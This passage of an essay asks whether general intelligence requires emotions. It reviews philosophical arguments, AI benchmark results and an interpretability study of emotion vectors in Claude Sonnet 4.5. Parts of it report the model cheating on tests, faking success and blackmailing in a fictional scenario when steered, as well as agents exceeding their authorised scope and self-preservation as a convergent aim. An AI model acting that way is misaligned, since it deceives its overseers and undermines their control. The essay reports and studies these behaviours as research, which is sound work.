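Some of his other examples include emotion-like machinery. In one, engineers take a mind like a dedicated charity worker's and replace the aim of saving lives with the aim of making paperclips. The argument allows that the resulting mind might grieve over every lost paperclip. In another, a single program contains a threatened agent and a crude "gun wielder" that punishes it for failing at some arbitrary task. The agent works hard at the task because it values its own survival above everything else. Such a program could have almost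 any goal and still be driven by something like fear.

Orthogonality therefore counts against only part of the strong version of the necessity claim. If affection involves caring about other people for their own sake, and a highly intelligent agent need not care about anyone, then such an agent need not have affection. But the claim also covers the mechanisms that interrupt an agent, direct its attention and get it moving, and orthogonality leaves open whether a sand-counter would need those. Armstrong also assumes that human-level AI is possible. A critic who thinks such AI would need emotions can accept his whole argument and still hold that the sand-counter would have them.

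Bostrom offers a substitute for some drives. Almost any agent with a future goal has a reason to survive, since it can usually do more for the goal if it still exists, and it also has a reason to gather information. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "basic drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. Filing a tax return, for example, serves most people's goals, but they wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

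This partly answers Ali Minai's argument that an agent without a sense of self-preservation could not succeed in a dangerous world. Such an agent could protect itself because it had to survive to achieve its goal. But it would have to notice the danger and work out what it meant in time. A woman who left a burning building only after reasoning that she had to survive to carry out her plans would do worse than one who ran immediately. Reasoning can replace drives when there is enough time, and Sloman's alarms are meant for emergencies that don't allow it.

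### Curiosity and the price of calculating

Curiosity is a good test case because it clearly helps with many kinds of learning and usually allows more time for thought than a fire does. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that a mind could do everything useful that curiosity does without feeling curious. It could estimate how useful a piece of information would be and then seek it out.

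The standard definition, which Bostrom gives, is

value of information = expected result of the best decision with the information − expected result of the best decision without it

A person can decide to investigate something by calculating what the information is worth, without any sense of wonder. Suppose a woman on a walk sees an odd patch of dirt. There is a 1% chance that it hides something worth $1,000, and digging would take $20 worth of effort. Digging would bring her $10 − $20 = −$10 on average, so she should walk on and get nothing. But suppose she could first poke the ground with a stick and find out for certain whether anything was there. She would then dig only in the 1% of cases where she would gain $980, for an average of $9.80. The information is therefore worth $9.80, and if poking takes $1 worth of effort, she should poke.

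But the calculation takes time too. If that time is worth five cents, and she passes a thousand ordinary leaves and stones for every patch worth poking, she will spend $50 worth of time on calculations to gain $8.80. Choosing a set of things to investigate takes even more calculation, because 20 possible investigations can be combined in over a million ways. She would also need to know the possible answers in advance and what each would be worth, but often the reason to investigate something odd is that she has no idea what it might be. Working out which calculations are worth doing is another calculation, so at some point she has to rely on a rule that she doesn't check.

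*If Anyone Builds It* anticipates some of this. A mind could study past cases in which investigating for no clear reason had proved useful, and draw a general policy from them. It might always investigate a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but investigate discoloured ground only when doing so took little effort. It would adjust the policy as it learned more.

That makes the burden manageable, but it largely removes the calculation. The mind now has a standing tendency to investigate odd things without first working out the benefit, which fits the definition of a drive and is close to what curiosity does in people. The supplement comes close to accepting this, since it treats the value of information as a role that many mechanisms could fill and allows that some AI systems might develop their own exploratory instincts. But it denies that these instincts would have to resemble the human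 ones, or that the mind would have to enjoy them.

Human curiosity is not an ideal design. People will spend an evening on a useless puzzle, and students who like the story of Thor throwing lightning bolts are often bored by the mathematics that explains lightning. A mind might do better with a tendency it could revise when that tendency stopped being useful. Metoyer's experiment, in which a plain novelty bonus worked better than a need that kept refilling, gives this a little support.

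More seriously, the supplement assumes a mind that is already smart and can look back over the history of successful curiosity. A young child has no such history. She has to explore before she can know that exploring is useful, and much of her later intelligence depends on what she finds. This suggests that a learner starting from nothing needs some push to explore before it can reason about whether to. It doesn't make the human emotion necessary, because an engineer could start a machine off with human records or a simple reward for novelty.

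Calculation can also give a reason to try something new without boredom. In the textbook problem, a player faces a row of levers that pay different amounts and doesn't have time to try them all. Say she has 100 pulls left, and a familiar lever pays $5 each time. A new lever always pays $9 or always pays $2, with a 30% chance that it is the good one. Her first pull on it will bring $4.10 on average, 90 cents less than the familiar lever. But there is a 30% chance that she will gain $4 on each of the other 99 pulls, which is worth $118.80 on average. She should try the new lever, however content she is with the old one, unless she is on her last pull and has no later pulls to benefit from what she learns.

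Someone choosing among levers with fixed payoffs has no reason to try another once she has found the best one. If the payoffs could change over time, a good calculation would include going back to check the others. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a superintelligence that wants only tasty cheesecake. It uses up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then keeps eating the best one until the end of time, whereas a person would get bored and do something else. Its intelligence would still be general, even though its life looks very narrow, because generality concerns what an agent can learn and do, and it would have explored any technology with the slightest chance of helping. Boredom may therefore explain why people keep changing what they do without being necessary for the ability to do many things.

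### Emotions as ways of thinking

Looking at curiosity and boredom separately may miss how emotions affect thinking as a whole. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known version of this idea. Li and colleagues quote him as saying in 1986 that the real question was "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotion". In his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*, he argued that emotions are different ways to think, each suited to a type of problem, and that mechanisms in the brain called selectors turn them on.

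When the woman whose friend repeated her secret is angry, she may go over what he owes her, and when she is afraid of losing him, she may imagine how each conversation could go wrong. Someone who had only one of these ways of thinking would bring it to every problem. Emotions also redirect thinking outside quarrels, as when a mathematician frustrated with one approach to a proof drops it and looks for another. Without that frustration, she might carry on with the first approach for weeks.

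This is probably the best version of the breadth claim, because it explains how emotion could help with algebra as well as with friends. But it also describes machinery that an engineer might build, such as a program that counts failed attempts and switches methods after ten. Minsky made no sharp distinction between emotions and other kinds of thinking, so it is unsurprising that Sloman says his own design overlaps considerably with Minsky's. They can sound like opponents largely because Minsky calls the ways of thinking emotions and Sloman keeps the word for something narrower. If every change in how one thinks is an emotion, then so is giving up mental arithmetic and drawing a diagram, and the necessity claim becomes trivial again. The remaining claim is that a general mind needs several quite different ways of thinking and a quick means of switching between them.

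The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a different objection to substitutes. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she doubts that anyone can separate pure rationality from emotion. She lists "Intelligence is all in the brain" among four fallacies in thinking about AI, and traces it to early work such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's claim that a system for manipulating symbols, much like a digital computer, has everything it needs for general intelligence.

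Mitchell's doubt is a problem for anyone who tries to replace emotions one by one. An engineer might build a good substitute for curiosity and another for fear, and still find that they did not work together. Human curiosity weakens when danger is near and recovers when it passes, and separate substitutes would need some way to do the same. But what holds for people may not hold for machines. Human reasoning evolved on top of older systems, so we would expect the two to be hard to separate in people, whether or not every mind has to be built that way. Even in people the separation is sometimes partial, and both sides can cite Elliot's case. Machines that reasoned well across many fields without anything like emotion would be better evidence against Mitchell.

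She also warns both sides against treating a name as evidence of what a mechanism does. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call such a part "G0034" and see whether they could convince anybody that it understood anything. The same test is useful for functional equivalents of emotion, because naming a robot's response to a low battery "anxiety" does not show that it does the job of anxiety in people. Sloman similarly objects to counting a program as "angry" because a variable with that name has changed its value.

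### Having something at stake

Some critics think that things matter to an animal because it can die, and that all these substitutes leave this out. Li and colleagues report that Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 to give machines an artificial equivalent of affect, based on keeping their internal conditions within safe limits. This would support motivation from within and lead the machines to preserve themselves.

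*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) develops the argument most fully. Events matter to an organism because it has to keep producing and repairing itself, and it depends on surroundings that may fail it. An animal trainer can use food as a reward because the animal already wants food. A number used as a reward has no such meaning for a program, so any goals the program seems to have are really its programmer's. Bruiger suspects that a machine able to pursue any goal, while having none of its own, "may prove to be a contradiction in terms". General intelligence may require an agent with its own purposes, which could compete with ours.

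The philosopher Margaret Boden argued in a lecture, discussed in Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), that robots will not take over because computers have no motives and do not care what happens. The reviewer agrees about the computers of the time, but complains that she never convincingly explains what is special about human motives or why a computer could not have them.

The same complaint applies to Bruiger. A learning program changes its behaviour when its reward goes up, whether or not the reward matters to it in his sense, and this was enough for AlphaGo to play Go extremely well. Suppose two robots have the same program and the same battery gauge, but when their batteries run out, one will be destroyed and the other will secretly get a new battery. They receive the same signals until then, so they learn the same things. Real danger could make a difference over many generations if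 the robots that ran down left no descendants. But selection would then have shaped the program, and an engineer could in principle copy that program into a machine that was never at risk.

Bruiger also defines intelligence biologically, as the ability to survive. Like Minai's, this definition settles much of the question in advance. It also makes every living species intelligent, including bacteria, so a stake in survival cannot explain why people can do so much more than bacteria. He attributes this difference to unstable conditions, which favour general abilities over fixed ones. He accepts that a tool with no interests would do as well for many purposes. Engineers can keep refining a self-driving car until it is reliable enough, and he recommends building such tools because they would be safer.

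The remaining argument concerns situations in which nobody has said what to do. A machine with no needs and no instructions may have no basis for deciding what to do next, whereas a hungry animal always has one. That is a reason to give an autonomous machine some standing aims, and simulated needs like those in homeostatic learning might be enough. Li and colleagues similarly think that a highly autonomous general AI might need a controlled system of internal drives, but they would leave out the unregulated anger and fear that people have. Their survey lists no working example of a machine that senses its own internal state and develops needs from it to preserve itself.

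Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, extends the bodily argument to ethics. He argues that only a being with a central nervous system can feel fear, pain and love throughout its body, and so fully understand what its actions do to others. He concludes that people should remain in charge, though he grants that AI may come to surpass them on almost every measure. If he is right, bodily feeling is necessary for sound ethics but not for general ability. His argument therefore supports the thesis only if intelligence includes knowing which goals are worth pursuing, and then only for goals that affect beings who can suffer.

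### Which need the arguments support

No argument here shows that a general mind must have the human repertoire of emotions. Mitchell's doubt comes closest, but her evidence is about people. Stewart defends human feeling specifically, but as a qualification for leadership. The orthogonality thesis counts against needing human aims, but it does not cover which mechanisms a mind needs. Boden's claim that computers don't care is not evidence either way about how much they can do.

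The case for functional equivalents is better, and it rests on limits on time and computing power. AIXI needs no shortcuts because its computing power is unlimited, but an agent that has to act before it has finished thinking needs something to interrupt it, something to make it look at odd things before it knows why, and probably some way to abandon a method that isn't working. Cheaper computing may reduce this need, but Gros's point about chaotic systems suggests that the need won't disappear.

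These equivalents don't fully match the thesis that emotions widen our abilities by competing with one another. An alarm stops one activity and starts another, and a tendency to investigate oddities can work without a rival. Even an agent with many motives might simply weigh them. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an imaginary mind that adds up its 200 strange desires into one score and, when a plan turns out badly, changes its predictions without any painful feeling. Armstrong thinks engineers could combine two programs with different goals into one that negotiates between them, probably with no loss of intelligence.

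Nobody has built either of these at a human level, and weighing 200 desires before every action would take a lot of computation. A defender of the thesis could therefore argue that letting drives compete takes less. Training both designs on many unfamiliar tasks with equal computing power would test this.

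## How general AI systems without bodily drives have become

Nobody has run that comparison on a large scale, but AI companies have built systems that can do many things despite having no body to feed or protect. If a mind without biological drives must be narrower than a human one, these systems should fall well short of the range of things humans can do.

The broadest AI systems without bodily drives are language models further trained to use computers and work through long problems. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes giving unrelated jobs to Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. One job was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to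 use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games. Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs.

Some models can also control robots. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version, and outperformed most systems built specifically for robots. By Anthropic's own account, the model can do this even on tasks it was not explicitly trained on. However, a simulated arm is easier to control than a real one.

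### Games without instructions

A model may do well at a familiar job because its training data described thousands of similar ones. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, is meant to avoid this by using games that nobody has seen before. It is the third test in a series that began with François Chollet's puzzles. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to try things, see what changes, and work out both the rules and what counts as winning. They require only a few basic notions that people already have. In one game, the player steers through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

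These games are a good place to look for the effects of lacking drives, because a player that does not explore makes no progress. Ali Minai argued that an agent without curiosity could not succeed in a changing world.

Before the release, about 500 members of the public played the games. ARC Prize did not pick them for their skill at puzzles, and people were able to solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

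Leading models at first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

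Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The harness used for the 99.9% score has OpenAI's own methods for managing context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers cannot use this software, so 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing companies.

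TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with OpenAI's methods Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had improved in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning. So a good deal of what these models lacked was memory, and even a curious person would play badly if she forgot her reasoning after every move.

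With OpenAI's methods, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they won. Astra's result is impressive by Chollet's standard of learning from little experience, although it had already learned from far more text than anyone could read.

It also used a lot of computing, with each run costing about $17,000 to $50,000 depending on the settings. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity on one game, though the price of a run covers much more than electricity. Still, the best argument for functional equivalents of emotion was that they save time and computing power, and a success that used this much computing does not refute it.

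ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It said at the launch that even a near-perfect score would not prove a system was one, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, while the real world is open-ended. Bakshi argues more generally that better benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence. The most important point for the thesis is that each game has a single goal and nothing else competes for the player's time. The results count against the idea that efficient exploration requires a biological drive, but we can learn little from them about how an agent without drives would divide its life between goals.

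### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, its horizon is five hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which may be only minutes.

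Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

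A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon does not always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour the difficulty rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

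A long horizon in software also measures persistence within one line of work, not the range of things a system can do. It still has some bearing on the thesis, because a week's work contains many smaller goals, and whoever does it must finish each one, settle for something good enough, or give up on a failing method. Those are most of the ways of stopping that Herbert Simon thought a mind needed. Elliot, the patient with frontal damage, could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. According to Anthropic, when one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, it coordinated over 1,000 copies working as subagents for eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop. That work did not obviously require feeling bored or frustrated.

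### Work that calls for judgment

Models do less well on real work than the longest horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

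Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, and so exaggerate what AI can do in messy surroundings. OpenAI's figures have a different weakness, since its staff choose which tasks to hand over and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. But other organisations have found a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, including the two that lead its index of general capability, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

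The gap is widest on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

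OpenAI's own research shows a similar contrast. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that coding agents let researchers test an experimental tool in a day instead of several, but still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. The agents also need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a good deal of effort to correct.

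A defender of the thesis could say that Elliot had the same condition. He did well on tests that came with a goal and a right answer, but badly when he had to judge what was worth doing.

The resemblance is loose, though. Elliot deliberated for hours and could not decide, whereas the models that designed tests for METR did produce designs, but not useful ones. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning has improved models most in mathematics and coding, where a program can check and reward each attempt immediately. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good one, so developers have much less to train on. People face the same delay and still develop good taste, perhaps because, as Sutskever suggested, their emotions give them an early sense of how things are going. If so, models may need a better running estimate of success, but that would not show that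 they need several conflicting emotions.

Better training could help decide between these explanations. If models learned good judgment from more feedback on open-ended work, without anything like competing drives, insufficient training would explain the present gap.

### Who sets the goals

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, and said people still set its research priorities. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT about the November update, reports that staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some of those working on the earlier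 stage had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

Anthropic's research works in a similar way. METR examined the company's data for eleven weeks and concluded that its models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, probably in large part because of AI. It thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

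This shows how the companies divide the work. It is weaker evidence about what the systems could do if left alone, because a company has good reasons to keep control of its own priorities. OpenAI's researchers think they are better than the agents at picking promising directions, but one of them was not at all sure this would last.

Models can already find many of their own sub-goals once someone gives them a larger goal. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. This doesn't show whether the business will make money, but it looks like a counterexample to Minai's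 view that a worker without drives could not find its own sub-goals.

Mollick still supplied the aim of making money. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the goal, but a designer set it. Neither case involves deciding what is worth wanting, which Claudius Gros thinks requires emotion. Agents have sometimes pursued aims that nobody assigned, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of how often models facing a difficult task go beyond their authorised scope.

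Gros's example of the parent who wants to lose at chess to a small child shows why it is hard to tell how much judgment of this kind a model has. A language model would probably handle the example easily, because people have written a great deal about playing with children. It could make the right choice without any affection for the child, by relying on what affectionate people have said.

### Learning from human text

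AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo, became extremely strong at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games to study. A separate copy learned each game, and none of them could follow a recipe or answer a letter. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes what game-playing programs have as "one kind of intelligence", the kind needed for two-person games of tactics and strategy.

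AlphaZero and language models both lack bodily drives, so drives cannot explain why AlphaZero is so much narrower. The comparison is more useful if it also includes people and rats.

| | Bodily drives | Learns from human culture | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | Yes | Very wide |
| Language models | No | Yes | Wide |
| Rats | Yes | No | Limited |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Very narrow |

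In these four cases, a wide range of abilities is more closely associated with human culture than with drives. Rats have all seven of Jaak Panksepp's emotional systems but do not learn algebra. However, the four cases differ in many other ways that could also affect their range. Rats have small brains, and AlphaZero's designers trained it only on board games, so it had no chance to develop broader abilities.

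The pattern does fit an idea that Bakshi takes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. On this view, human intelligence is distinctive because people copy one another accurately, so knowledge builds up over generations and no individual has to work everything out. A woman who learns algebra is using the work of people who died centuries ago. If her intelligence counts as general, it would be unfair to disqualify a language model for also learning from others.

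Language models learn from text written by people who had emotions. These people wrote about what they were curious about, afraid of or hoping for, so their interests determined which questions had answers in the text. A traveller can follow an explorer's map without sharing the explorer's curiosity, but this does not show that anyone would have drawn the map without it. Similarly, language models are good evidence that a mind can have a wide range of abilities without bodily drives of its own, but very poor evidence that such a range could have arisen in a world where nobody had those drives.

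The unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 only partly avoid this problem. Astra could not have read the solutions, but it kept track of the games in a shorthand resembling algebra and computer code, both of which people invented. Models also learn concepts of emotion from text, and these concepts may influence their behaviour, so the models may not be clear examples of minds without emotion.

Reading may even replace some lessons that people usually learn through feeling. The two young adults with frontal damage from infancy grew up in good homes and still reasoned about morality like small children. Bakshi reports a 2024 study in which GPT-4 models did as well as people or better on most tests of understanding what others believe and intend. Other researchers found that rewording the questions substantially lowered models' scores on such tests, so this understanding may have been fragile, and these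 models are now old. Understanding beliefs also differs from moral reasoning, but a system can evidently learn a good deal about people without growing up among them.

A much better test would be a program that became broadly capable without drives or human data, and AlphaZero is far from that.

### Whether human intelligence is general

All these comparisons take the human range as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. It says that evolution made people good at what their survival required, and that people overestimate their range because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Walking across a cluttered room feels easier to us than playing chess, but it is harder for a machine. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess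 player ever, but ordinary computers play far better, so the paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that people's limited memory, attention and lifespan let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps where people are incapable.

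If they are right, emotions may help explain what people are especially good at better than they explain the breadth of human intelligence. Fear and attachment direct a child's attention to faces, dangers and other people's moods, and she becomes very good at recognising them. That specialisation would not explain how she can also learn algebra. A mind without the same drives might then have a different range of abilities, though not necessarily a smaller one. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics. But the model scored 7.8% in the Standard harness on games that ordinary people can solve.

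The argument damages the thesis less than it first appears to, because Carlsen's losses to computers concern how well people do one thing, and generality is about how many different things they can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", and the thesis only has to explain that range. Their argument does make the word "narrower" harder to defend, because Sol can do things that no person has done but fails at things that most people can do. Whether its range is narrower than ours depends on which tasks we count and how much weight we give to each.

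## Emotion-like states in language models

Language models learn about emotion from human text. Representing a customer's anger or a character's fear helps a model predict what that person will say next. If these representations also influence how the model acts when it performs tasks for users, its range of abilities is weaker evidence against the thesis that human general intelligence depends on emotions.

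Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most advanced models available when they studied it. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the model.

### Finding the emotion vectors

The team listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. A story about a desperate tenant who gets an eviction notice, for example, had to show the desperation through actions, thoughts and bodily sensations, without using the word "desperate" or a direct synonym.

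When a language model reads text, each token produces a long list of numbers at every layer, or stage of processing. The researchers averaged these numbers over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. Then they compared the emotions:

emotion vector = average activity for one emotion − average activity across all emotions

If the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for the desperate stories and (3, 3) across all emotions, the "desperate" vector would be (2, −1). The team also removed from each vector the main patterns from emotionally neutral conversations. They could then measure how far the model's activity pointed in the direction of any emotion, or add some of that emotion's vector to the activity and see what changed. Adding a vector in this way is called steering.

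The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user said they had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and changed nothing else, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers.

### Choosing between activities

To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers described 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer from every possible pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They used the answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

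Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). But the vectors might not have affected the model's choices; it might only have learned that fraud is both hostile and wrong. To test this, the team steered the model with the vectors while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303.

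On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity rated D points above its rival is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If two activities start with equal scores, a gain of 212 points for one raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%, while a loss of 303 points instead lowers it to about 15%. Across the 35 vectors the team tried, the original correlations closely predicted the steering effects (r = 0.85).

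This is good evidence that the vectors help cause the model's stated preferences. Choosing between activities is also a small part of what Elliot, the patient with frontal damage, could no longer do. But the model was choosing from a list someone else had written, and it did not have to carry out its choice or give anything up for it. Before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, the model had much the same preferences, except that it was less averse to harmful activities. So it had probably learned most of its preferences from human text.

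Steering the model toward "desperate" or away from "calm" also made it more likely to cheat on programming tests that it could not pass honestly, and to resort to blackmail in a fictional office. The blackmail tests used an earlier, unreleased version of the model. Steering with the "desperate" vector could increase cheating without any sign of emotion in the model's writing, so it changed more than the tone. Very strong "angry" steering seemed to disrupt the model's planning, much as Aaron Sloman would expect an emotion to do.

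### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state. A woman who is angry with a friend usually stays angry while she reads a recipe, but the model's vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so "angry" would probably fade. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in fiction.

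The team looked for a more lasting state by training a detector to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. The detector did much better than chance on dialogues like those it was trained on. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers suspected it had picked up quirks of the training dialogues.

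A language model may not need a lasting state, because its attention mechanism can retrieve an emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant. The model may also have a lasting state that the probes missed. But if it has none, the vectors lack the kind of lasting influence that neuromodulators, according to Claudius Gros, have over how an animal spends its time.

### Why a general system might need such signals

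*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses the Anthropic study to argue that emotion-like states may be necessary for general intelligence. The paper is mainly about whether AI could be conscious, but this argument does not depend on the answer. Its co-authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed the 2007 measure of intelligence.

The argument starts from the fact that a general system will meet situations nobody prepared it for. It does better if it can notice when its approach is failing, when the stakes have risen or when something unexpected has happened, and change its strategy to suit. To do this, it needs signals that sum up its situation and are available throughout the system. In animals, emotions provide these signals. Frustration indicates that a strategy is failing, fear switches an animal from exploring to defending itself,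 and calm indicates that there is time to think. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that language models have developed a partial version of the same solution because they too have to be flexible.

This argument develops Herbert Simon's idea of interrupts and Marvin Minsky's idea that emotions are ways of thinking. It is plausible, but a simple count of failed attempts could also serve as such a signal, so the argument supports only the need for a functional equivalent of emotion. It also gives no reason to think that the signals must conflict.

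Some of Anthropic's examples look like signals of this kind. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. In training tasks, the "frustrated" vector became active when software did not respond as expected.

### Imitation of human characters

Chandaria and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own argument. The researchers found the vectors by having the model write about fictional characters, and the vectors respond to any character's emotions. The model may have learned them because it had to predict human writing, not because a flexible agent needs them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly points out that a model can learn from text how fear, anger, joy and shame relate to one another without having any emotional life.

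Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the representations probably come from learning to model characters, but argue that they still matter. The assistant is itself a character the model plays, so whatever the model uses to predict characters also affects how it does its work.

Imitation would explain why the vectors exist and match the right words. Chandaria and colleagues think it would not explain vectors that reorganised how the model works on a task, for example by making it stop exploring and use what it has already learned. They regard the steering results as suggestive evidence that the vectors do this. But desperate people in stories often cut corners, and a good imitation of one would do the same, so imitation would also explain why a model cheats more when researchers add the "desperate" vector.

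They recognise this difficulty and propose asking whether the signals have the effects that a general system would need or only those that human text describes. A useful response to an impossible programming test would be to check the requirements and report that they conflict, but adding the "desperate" signal made the model more likely to fake success. So far, this looks more like a copy of a human weakness than something that helps a system be general. A milder or better-timed signal might still help, as mild stress can help people.

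Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes what a person is motivated to do, and that these changes persist for a while. They think Claude's vectors, by contrast, only influence its output, as any other feature of the context does, because the structure of the computation for each token is fixed.

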